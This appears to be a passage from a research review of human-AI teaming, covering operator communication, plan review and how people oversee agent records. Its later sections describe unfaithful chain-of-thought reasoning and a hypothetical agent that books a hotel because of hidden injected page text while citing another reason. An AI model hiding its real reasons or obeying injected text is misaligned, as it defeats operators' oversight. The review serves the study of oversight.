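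Both experiments tested what people see and whether they answer questions, but the extended SAT model's larger claim is that exchanging reasons and corrections during a changing task improves the team's performance. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on the original model used static decisions that did not depend on one another. A correction has little value in such a task because much of its benefit comes from the agent using it in later decisions.

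A direct test would need a mission in which earlier decisions affect later ones. One group could correct the agent's assumptions, while another would see the same information but could only accept or reject the agent's plans. Some of the agent's beliefs about the operators should be wrong, and so should some of the information that leads operators to make corrections. The experimenters could then compare how many mistakes each group fixed, how many the corrections introduced, and how long the corrections took.

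## Who sends information, and when

A correction helps only if it reaches the agent in time. If the supply drone's operator reports at 14:19 that the western airspace is open, the drone can still take the shorter route. By 14:40 it will be well along the eastern route, and the same message will save little or nothing. The value of a message therefore depends on who sends it, what prompts it and when it arrives, as well as what it contains.

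### Pushing and pulling

Pushing information means sending it before anyone requests it, and pulling means requesting it. For example, the drone circles while it waits for a wind report from the operator, using 1% of its battery every minute. The operator pushes the report by sending it as soon as the clinic provides it. If the operator forgets, the drone has to pull the report by asking for it.

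Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, measured message delays in an experiment with 20 three-person crews operating a simulated drone. Half the crews communicated by voice and half by typed chat. On average, a typed message waited 10.5 seconds before its recipient opened it. At that rate, someone who asks for a figure waits about 21 seconds for the question and the answer to be opened, plus the time both people spend typing. A teammate can spare them this wait by sending the figure early.

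Crews with shorter delays performed better, although crews that were already in trouble may have been slower to open their messages. Speech has no such delay, but the crews that used it did not score significantly higher, possibly because spoken messages interrupt people, who can leave written ones until they are ready. The voice crews did average more points in every mission, so the experiment, with only ten crews of each kind, may have been too small to detect a real advantage.

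To push information well, the sender has to anticipate what a teammate will need and when, which is one use of a shared mental model. If a message arrives too early, the recipient has to remember it and it may go out of date, but if it arrives too late, the recipient has already asked for it. If an agent sends everything to avoid both problems, the operator has to sort through it.

Even useful messages take attention from other work. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier simulation in which one operator controlled four unmanned vehicles. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered particularly when the operator had to communicate.

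In their own experiment, Rebensky and colleagues used an interface that reduces interruptions by adding each possible target to a list, which the operator opens when ready. In one version, the agent classifies the target and waits for the operator to confirm. In another, it acts on its own classification and lets the operator change it afterwards. The agent sends the same information in both versions, but the second requires less of a busy operator because no reply is needed. However, a wrong classification goes uncorrected if the operator never opens the notice.

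Messages may be most useful when they identify something the recipient has to do. In the supervision experiments described earlier, for example, the unmanned aircraft sent requests for the operator to control their altitude and speed.

Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, recommend that teams agree in advance how they will share information, and that agents adjust how much they send when people are short of time. This advice comes from a literature review and expert workshops, so it still needs testing.

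### A drone crew with a software pilot

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) point out in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that much less is known about people and agents working as a coordinated unit than about people using automation. The main experiment by Cooke and colleagues addresses this gap by making an agent one of three crew members who each need information from the others.

The crew flies a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot controls the aircraft, and the photographer operates the camera. They communicate only by typed chat.

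Each target requires three exchanges in order. First, the navigator gives the pilot the target's details. The pilot and photographer then agree on a speed and altitude. Finally, the photographer reports whether the photo is good, so that the pilot knows whether to leave. If the first message is late, the aircraft may reach the target before the pilot and photographer have agreed how high to fly.

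The experimenters compared three kinds of pilot, with ten crews for each. The first was a software agent with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, built with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. The second was an ordinary participant. The third was a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. The 70 participants, mostly men, were students at Arizona State University. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets in each.

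Crews started every mission with 1,000 points and lost points for alarms, missed targets and slow photography. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Software pilot | Participant as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (up to 1,000) | 608 | 764 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
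| Updates on own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with an experimenter as pilot scored significantly higher than the others. Their odds of successfully handling a surprise, such as a new target in the middle of a mission, were about four times those of crews with a participant as pilot and about seven times those of crews with the software pilot.

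Crews with the software pilot scored about as well overall as crews with a participant as pilot (the 44-point difference was not statistically significant), but they were significantly less efficient at the targets, where the three members had to coordinate most closely.

The overall scores also make the software pilot look better than it was. In four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates, even though they sent it clear messages on time. The experimenters treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for studying how a working agent coordinates, but an organisation that used the agent would have to deal with those failures.

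### Did these crews pull more than they pushed?

Crews with the software pilot sent the fewest updates, and they also asked the fewest questions in both the first and last missions. Averaged over those two missions, they asked about four questions for every ten updates, compared with about six for every ten in the other two groups. These published counts do not support Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that crews with the software pilot asked for more information than they volunteered.

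The crews with the software pilot repeated requests more often and did not change how they communicated, which is the evidence that they coordinated less well. In the other two groups, people asked fewer questions in the last mission than in the first, which suggests that they had learned to send information before a teammate asked. The crews with the software pilot kept asking five or six questions per mission, although they had asked fewer to begin with and so had less room to improve.

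The best crews asked the most questions, so asking for information is not in itself a sign of poor teamwork. The experimenter's script called for timely questions, and the other two members may have learned from them what a pilot needs and when. For example, if the pilot asks the navigator for the altitude limit before each of the first three targets, the navigator may offer it before the fourth.

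Cooke and colleagues suggest that an agent that pushes and pulls information in this way could help train crews. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from communication, because the experimenters were also more practised at flying the aircraft. A fairer test would give equally skilled pilots different scripts, one with well-timed questions and one without.

The research group has a more direct measure of coordination than counting messages. For each target, it compares the times of the three exchanges:

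coordination score = (feedback time − information time) / (feedback time − negotiation time)

Suppose the navigator sends the target's details at minute 12, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude at minute 14, and the photographer confirms the photo at minute 15. The score is 3/1, or 3. If the navigator instead sent the details at minute 14.5, after the altitude discussion, the score would be 0.5/1, or 0.5. A score below 1 means the first two exchanges happened in the wrong order.

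Above 1, a higher score is not necessarily better. Crews using typed chat scored lower than crews using voice, but Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a different way of coordinating rather than a worse one. Cooke and colleagues do not give these scores for the experiment with the software pilot, so the evidence linking those crews' messages to their coordination depends on observers' ratings. Two observers rated, for each target, whether the right information reached the right person in time, and their agreement was only fair.

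### Limited language and limited anticipation

The software pilot had trouble understanding the range of language people normally use, so Cooke and colleagues gave participants templates for their messages. For each point on the route, the navigator had to state its name, type, speed limit, altitude limit and radius in full sentences. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles published from 2004 to 2021, also describes agents' limited language as an obstacle to teamwork.

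The instructions show that a message could fail because of its wording or its timing. The pilot might not recognise "haere" as the target "H-area", because the misspelling resembles "here". The navigator was also asked to put everything in one message, because another message could arrive in between. For example, the navigator might name SEL as the next point, and the photographer might then ask for an altitude above 3,000 feet at the current target. Although each message is clear by itself, the pilot could wrongly apply that altitude to SEL, and then be confused when the navigator added that SEL had no restrictions.

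The templates may partly explain the low counts in the table. A navigator who has to write five full sentences has less time to send updates. A complete message also includes several details that teammates would otherwise have to ask for, so fewer questions could result from the templates rather than poor teamwork.

Limited language explains only part of the software pilot's poor performance, because the pilot could receive a well-formed message and still fail to ask for missing information in time. Before the experiment, it flew 120 test runs with simple simulated teammates and averaged 889 points for its own performance. With human teammates it averaged only 608, while participants averaged 764 as pilots. The software could evidently fly well when its teammates behaved predictably. People send information late, in the wrong order or not at all, and a good pilot has to notice the gap and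 ask. The technical failures may also have caused some of the drop.

People might have communicated differently just because they knew that the pilot was a machine. Cooke and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment in which all 20 crews had a human pilot. They told half the crews that the pilot was synthetic and the other half that the pilot was a person at another location. The two groups scored almost the same, at 256 and 259 points, which suggests people's beliefs about the pilot were not the main cause of the later inefficiency. The deception may not have worked well, though, because 90% of the people told that the pilot was synthetic later said they had suspected a human. The experimenters think the wording of the question encouraged this answer.

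Crews that thought they had a synthetic pilot made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other group. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a need to control the automation, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

A researcher could study language and anticipation separately by having a person play the agent. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used this method to study how pushing information relates to trust. In one condition of the proposed study, the person would act as if they understood only messages that fit the templates. In another, they would understand every message but never ask for missing information. If crews did much worse in the second condition, a better language component would not be enough to fix the agent.

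### Who may send messages in a shared kitchen

Language models have since removed much of the difficulty with ordinary sentences. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an agent built on the language model GPT-4o mini to compare directions of communication. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants or intends, and it is mutual when both partners do this.

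A participant and the agent each controlled a cook in a game based on *Overcooked*. They made three kinds of burger to order in a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles, where they could block each other. Beef left too long in the pan caught fire. The burgers shared ingredients, so a cook who picked up bread could be making any of the three. The experimenters intended this ambiguity to make communication useful.

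Participants were assigned to one of four groups. In the first, both the participant and the agent could send messages. In the second, only the agent could; in the third, only the participant could; and in the fourth, neither could. The agent wrote sentences of fewer than ten words, for example to say what it planned to cook. Participants clicked buttons to send set messages such as "We need beef".

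Everyone played three games with each of two versions of the agent. One version periodically wrote a short description of the participant's habits, such as starting with the most urgent order, and used this partner model to plan. The other version did not. Of the 80 people recruited, 68 provided usable data. The table shows the average of each person's best score in three games.

| Who could send messages | Agent without partner model | Agent with partner model |
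|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Participant only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that two-way communication lowered performance and that the partner model did not significantly affect it. The group with two-way communication had the lowest average score with both versions of the agent, about 15 points below the group with no messages, which is roughly the value of the lowest-scoring burger.

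The evidence for this drop is weaker than the conclusion implies. The paper states that communication had a statistically significant effect on scores but gives no p-value, and neither of the differences between the two groups would be convincing by itself. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a difference of 16 points (standard error about 10) when the agent had the partner model and 13 points (standard error about 9) when it did not.

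Two-way communication was also rare. Most participants who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. The participant-only group therefore had almost the same experience as the group with no messages, yet scored about 7 points lower. Either the unused buttons distracted them, or the gap was due to chance, which can produce differences about that large between groups of 16 to 18 people. The experiment tested the effect of having a two-way channel available more than the effect of using it.

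The failure counts give some evidence that the agent's messages were a distraction. The two-way group, in which the agent could also send messages, averaged 0.77 more failures, such as missed orders and fires, than the participant-only group. Participants said the agent's messages were hard to attend to while playing. Some also noticed that the agent did not always do what it said it would, which is worse than sending no message if a partner plans around it. But people who read the messages said they helped them avoid work the agent was already doing.

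### Feeling understood

Participants did not know which version of the agent had the partner model. Zhang and colleagues report that people in every group felt better understood by that version, with a small but statistically significant effect. However, the paper's table of questionnaire results shows the opposite for the group in which only participants could send messages. Their average agreement that the agent understood them was 3.59 out of 5 with the partner model and 4.00 without it. In the other three groups, agreement was 0.1 to 0.4 points higher with the partner model.

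The table may have these two numbers swapped, since reversing them would make the results fit the reported effect much better. If the numbers are correct, the average benefit across all participants is less than 0.1 points. The finding is plausible but needs checking against the original data.

Even if people did feel better understood, their teams were no more successful. With a fixed, rule-based partner, the partner model raised the agent's average score from 116 to 136, though each version played only ten games. People may have gained less from the model because they adapted to whichever agent they had. A rule-based partner cannot adapt, so the agent has to do all the adjusting.

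Most participants used the agent's actions to judge whether it understood them. They felt understood when it did a different job from theirs, such as cooking beef while they chopped lettuce.

### When watching is enough

The kitchen and the drone crew differed in what the partners could see. In the kitchen, both players could see every ingredient, every order and what the other cook was holding, so a message that the agent was fetching beef often repeated what was already on the screen. In the drone crew, the pilot could not see the altitude the photographer needed, so watching the aircraft could not replace a message.

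Even when teammates can see everything, an action may reveal a plan too late. A cook who picks up bread could be making any burger. Picking up beef next rules out a plain lettuce burger, but by then their partner may have started the same order. A message would have prevented this, but it would have taken time to send and read.

Suppose the players can see each other but still start the same burger on one order in five, wasting 10 seconds each time, and a message that prevents this takes 4 seconds. Sending a message for every order would take 4 seconds to save an average of 2, so the team would do better without it. If the players could not see each other and duplicated half the orders, the same message would save an average of 5 seconds and be worthwhile. It would also be worthwhile for players who can see each other if the agent sent it only when both seemed to be starting the same order,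 because messages would then take an average of 0.8 seconds per order.

The burden of communicating also depends on the interface. Participants in the kitchen task moved their cook with the arrow keys and had to use a mouse to send a message. Speech might have left their hands free, but it could also have interrupted them more. The result therefore does not apply to a planning task in which the operator has several minutes and nothing else to do.

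Watching an agent is informative only if its actions are easy to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that some participants looked for regular sequences, such as one task always coming straight after another, while others looked for a division of labour. An agent that often changes its plan could confuse both groups, even if each change is an improvement. Designers could have the agent keep a stable role when several plans are about equally good, and send a message when it has to change.

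The supply drone needs both kinds of communication. The operator can see on the map that the drone has turned west, so a message announcing the turn adds little. But the drone cannot infer from the operator's actions that the western airspace reopened at noon.

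## Agents that plan, explain and ask in ordinary language

An agent built on a language model can accept a correction in an ordinary sentence, such as "the western airspace reopened at noon". It can also write out its plan, give reasons and ask what the operator prefers. The software pilot in Cooke and colleagues' drone crew understood so little free text that its teammates had to follow a template when writing to it.

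These agents also do far more between one decision and the next. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser, writes and runs code, and works with files. The prototype shows a written explanation of each action alongside screenshots. Such agents can work for minutes or hours, so the full record is long and few people read all of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb for oversight.

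An operator who won't read everything can still review the plan before work starts, answer the agent's questions while it works, or inspect part of the record afterward.

### Reviewing and editing the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people recruited online. The agent used GPT-3.5, now an old model, to handle six everyday tasks in a simulation. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Participants were split into four groups of 60 to 64, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could approve, correct or replace each action during execution.

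Three of the six initial plans had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Those who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the sound and the flawed plans, so their sensitivity (d′) was close to zero. Participants who could edit the plans were no better at matching their trust to a plan's quality. He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people by looking plausible, since all were clearly structured and covered most of the task.

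This measure is harsh because it counts trust as a mistake whenever a plan is below the top grade. The credit card plan had a middling grade, yet the agent carried it out correctly for 78% of the people who left everything to it. The trip plan had the top grade, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements, and it succeeded for only 6%. A participant who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the trip plan would usually have been right about the outcome, but the measure would have marked both judgments wrong.

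Trust in the execution is a fairer test. In the currency task, the agent failed every time participants could not edit the plan, yet slightly more than half of those participants trusted the execution. Approving each action did not help, because the agent never asked them to approve the missing transaction. They had to notice an omission, as with the Recommender's missing rain symbol.

The table shows how often the agent achieved the correct result.

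| Task (initial plan) | Person not involved | Person takes part in execution | Person edits plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting (sound) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking (sound) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip planning (sound) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
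| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan fixed the currency task for about one person in ten, but significantly worsened results on the alarm task, where the plan was already correct. Taking part in execution helped significantly only on the trip task, where people could reject the wrong itinerary. The overall averages did not differ significantly. People who took part in both stages also reported a higher workload, and taking part in either stage lowered people's confidence in that stage.

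Whether people should edit plans therefore depends on how often the plans are wrong. As agents improve, more of their plans will already be correct, and editing those can only make them worse. Reviewing a plan also cannot replace checking how the agent carries it out. About a third of the plans with the top grade led to a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

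Users can also edit a plan to add their own preferences, but this experiment could not test that use because its task descriptions already stated what the user wanted. When 12 people familiar with agents tried Magentic-UI, they often edited its plans for this reason. Adding a preference is easier than finding an error, because people know what they want without checking the agent's work. Most participants also changed the plan while the agent was running, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to have a fixed idea of what to do and did not adapt.

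### Asking the operator

An agent can also learn preferences by asking. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a shared workspace where a person and an agent can act at the same time and send messages at any point. The researchers used it for planning trips, writing the related-work sections of research papers and analysing tables of data.

In the simulated tests, another language model played the user and had information about the task that the agent lacked. The researchers compared fully autonomous agents with agents that decided at each point whether to act, send a message or wait. With GPT-4o, the communicating agent's finished trip plans scored an average of 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.59 for the autonomous agent's. But the communicating agent finished 74% of its plans within the step limit, compared with 87% for the autonomous agent. If unfinished plans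 count as zero, the communicating agent averages 0.49 and the autonomous agent 0.52. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the communicating agent keeps its advantage, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.57.

Shao and colleagues also studied 99 real people in 150 sessions, all of which produced a finished result. People preferred the result they produced with the agent to the autonomous agent's result in 86% of cases for trip planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. This supports involving a person, but does not show how much the agent's questions contributed. The autonomous agent had only the initial request, while the collaborative agent also had everything the person told it later. Working directly on the task also made up 21% to 32% of people's actions.

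Instead of relying on a count of questions, Shao and colleagues measured how evenly the person and the agent took the initiative. If p is the person's share of the messages that direct the work or establish a common understanding, the score is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 1 when both sides contribute equally and 0 when one side contributes all such messages. It averaged 0.88 for trips, which is what a single session would score if one side sent about 70% of these messages, and 0.63 for related work, which is equivalent to about 84%. The score doesn't show which side led, but in the related-work task it was often the person, who had to give the agent step-by-step instructions.

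Communication failures occurred in 65% of the sessions with real people. For example, agents worked without telling the person what they were doing, did not report that they had finished, or repeated questions the person had already answered. These failures matter more when the person and the agent can both act at any time. Even so, when 20 professionals in each of two fields compared this arrangement with taking turns, 70% preferred it.

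Mozannar and colleagues counted how often their agent, Magentic-UI, asked for help, but only with simulated users. They gave it 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and running code.

| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Average requests in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None | None |
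| A more capable model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| The same model as the agent, with information about the task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Mozannar and colleagues present this as evidence that even light human feedback can help. But the requests for help cannot explain most of the gain, because accuracy in the last row rose by nearly 22 percentage points while the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none. It had access to a plan written by a person who had solved the task, which a real operator would rarely have.

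The agent asked so few questions because it was instructed to try everything else first. Several of the 12 real participants wanted more questions when a task was vague, and two of them preferred answering several at once to being interrupted repeatedly. That preference fits Lakhmani's finding that people missed more targets when a robot asked them questions.

Magentic-UI always asks for approval before actions that its developers classed as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and never before harmless ones, such as scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Half the participants thought the agent did not need approval to put an item in a shopping cart, though several wanted to approve payments. Four also wanted to be able to propose an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting the action. The supply drone's operator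 had the same problem with a one-way display.

### Finding errors in the record

An agent asks only about the gaps it recognises, and it may fill the others with assumptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, with 12 people each, to examine whether people find such assumptions in Magentic-UI's record. The first study appears to cover the same sessions as the user test described above, because both papers quote the same participants. It therefore adds detail but not independent evidence.

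One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In a pizza order, the record listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held only two, and the participant believed it.

Participants found the record wordy and repetitive, perhaps partly because such records have to serve different readers. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* notes that surveys of the field treat such records as a tool for debugging and evaluation. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of people who build multi-agent systems, found that what transparency meant also depended on a person's role. A developer looking for a fault may need every action, while an operator may need only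 the one assumption that changes the answer.

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct and could still consult the full record.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
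|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The ranking is tentative because each step up in the first column is a difference of about three judgements out of 23, and each summary came with different questions. The times include participants thinking aloud.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps without showing that the agent misread a price in one of them. A list of assumptions is easier to check because the reader may already know whether they are true. For example, someone who reads that the agent assumed there would be no guests will know whether they plan to bring any. RoboLeader's reasons probably helped in the same way, by pointing people to a message they could check.

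For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface based on the list of requirements and assumptions and added more information about the agent's process. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than they were without the new interface. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

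People who read a model's written reasoning, instead of a log of its actions, face a similar risk. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation with no explanation. Showing the model's reasoning significantly increased people's trust in wrong answers. They recognised right answers well but detected wrong ones poorly, perhaps because the reasoning simply made them more likely to agree. Another kind of explanation kept people relatively accurate on both, so the problem may be the kind of explanation used.

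*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. Those who agreed with the model and trusted it more detected fewer errors. Participants often failed to notice when the reasoning left out a step, possibly because they filled it in themselves. Such omissions are a particular problem in fluent text because a paragraph can read smoothly without one of its premises, whereas a missing symbol leaves a visible gap on a chart.

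### Knowing when to look closely

Operators with a good display still have to decide when to study it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

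Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code as 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the remaining defects.

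A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and participants did about as well overall after a visible failure as before one (40% compared with 39%). If the effect is real, it adds to the automation conundrum, because people working with a better agent see fewer failures that would prompt them to check.

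Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Dissanayake and colleagues also showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this improvement. Their results also showed participants that code could pass the check and still be wrong, which is a more specific warning than a general reminder to be careful.

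Watching the agent closely can also narrow what an operator sees. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as ones steering shoppers towards a worse choice. Supervision helped people avoid these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused on the agent's path and noticed less elsewhere on the page. The display showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 participants said they had to guess its intentions. The nuclear operators who monitored the plant-wide agent may have had a similar problem.

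### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

In most of the laboratory experiments on vehicles and robots, the researchers designed the displayed reasons to match the simulated agent's decision. The Recommender's charts, for example, showed its actual calculation, including its mistakes. A language model's written reasons, however, may leave out something that influenced its answer.

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe directly, so they often look for contradictions in what the model does. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different plausible argument each time. A general tendency to say yes would explain both answers better than either argument does. Researchers also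 add a hint to a question, such as the answer the user prefers, and check whether the model adopts the hinted answer and argues for it without mentioning the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites 2023 work by Turpin and others suggesting that earlier models often made false claims about why they gave an answer.

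Another method is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If a model gives the same answer despite a mistake in a crucial step, the answer may not have depended on that step. The model could also have silently corrected the mistake, so this test is not conclusive either.

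More recent evidence is mixed. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the researchers tested only hints about the user's opinion, on one set of exam questions. Other work it reviews found that a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits important factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. An operator who has learned to read one model's reasoning therefore cannot assume that another's is as informative.

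Operators may not see the model's original reasoning. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of it. *Lie to Me* mentions evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. A summary could leave out the sentence that revealed what actually influenced the answer, so even if tests show that the full reasoning is faithful, the summary the operator sees may not be.

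For each factor in a decision, there are four possibilities.

| | The factor influenced the decision | The factor did not influence the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The display mentions it | The operator can check a real reason | The operator checks a reason that made no difference |
| The display omits it | The influence is hidden | The operator can notice that the agent ignored it |

The Recommender's charts produced only the top-left and bottom-right cases. A language model can produce all four, and the operator may not be able to tell them apart.

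Suppose an agent books a hotel because text hidden on the hotel's web page instructed AI agents to choose it, but the agent explains only that the hotel is close to the station. The operator confirms this on a map and approves the booking. The check was accurate but did not reveal the hidden instruction or the cheaper hotel next door.

Corrections also become less dependable. If the operator replies that they will arrive by car, the agent might recommend the same hotel and now praise its parking. The operator cannot be sure whether the agent reconsidered its choice or only found a new justification, because a hotel may have several real advantages. But when the agent's reasons change and its choice does not, the operator has grounds to compare the alternatives independently.

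An operator can still treat an agent's stated reasons as claims to check. "The airspace is closed" is worth checking even if the closure did not influence the route. But the operator should not treat the statement as a reliable account of how the agent decides, or use it alone to predict what the agent will do next. This limitation weakens one of the main benefits Lyons expected from knowing an agent's analytical method, the ability to anticipate a bad plan.

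Designers can reduce this dependence by showing facts that ordinary software has recorded, such as the pages the agent opened, the commands it ran and the current contents of the cart. The participant who believed the false pizza record could have found the mistake by looking at the cart. These records show what the agent did and the results, but not why it did it.

### Which earlier findings have been tested again

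None of these experiments exactly repeats a study from a vehicle simulator or control room, but several test similar ideas.

| Earlier finding | Test with language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons can make people accept more advice without catching more errors | Model reasoning shown with answers, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | Similar, with more trust in wrong answers |
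| People can rate a display highly without making better decisions | New interface for an agent's record, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Similar: more confidence in missed errors, no clear gain in accuracy |
| A well-designed display can save time | The same interface | Supported, with 12 people |
| People check more closely when they expect errors | Hidden defects after visible failures, by Dissanayake and colleagues | Weak support, because the display did not vary |

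Zhang and colleagues also tested two-way communication with a language-model agent in a kitchen game, but their study was too small to show whether messages helped or distracted people.

Unlike the experiments on the SAT model, the experiments with language models described here did not add reasons, forecasts and uncertainty one at a time. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) applies the three SAT levels to newer agents and suggests showing more to people who are unfamiliar with a task. This is a design framework, so researchers still need to measure the benefit of each level. Uncertainty information helped Mercado and colleagues' participants reject bad advice, but that finding may not carry over to language models, because a model's statement that it is unsure might be as unfaithful as the other reasons it gives.

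Most of the newer studies also lasted an hour or less, while operators may supervise an agent for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The researchers changed the interface to address problems they had found in the tutors' work, with mixed success.
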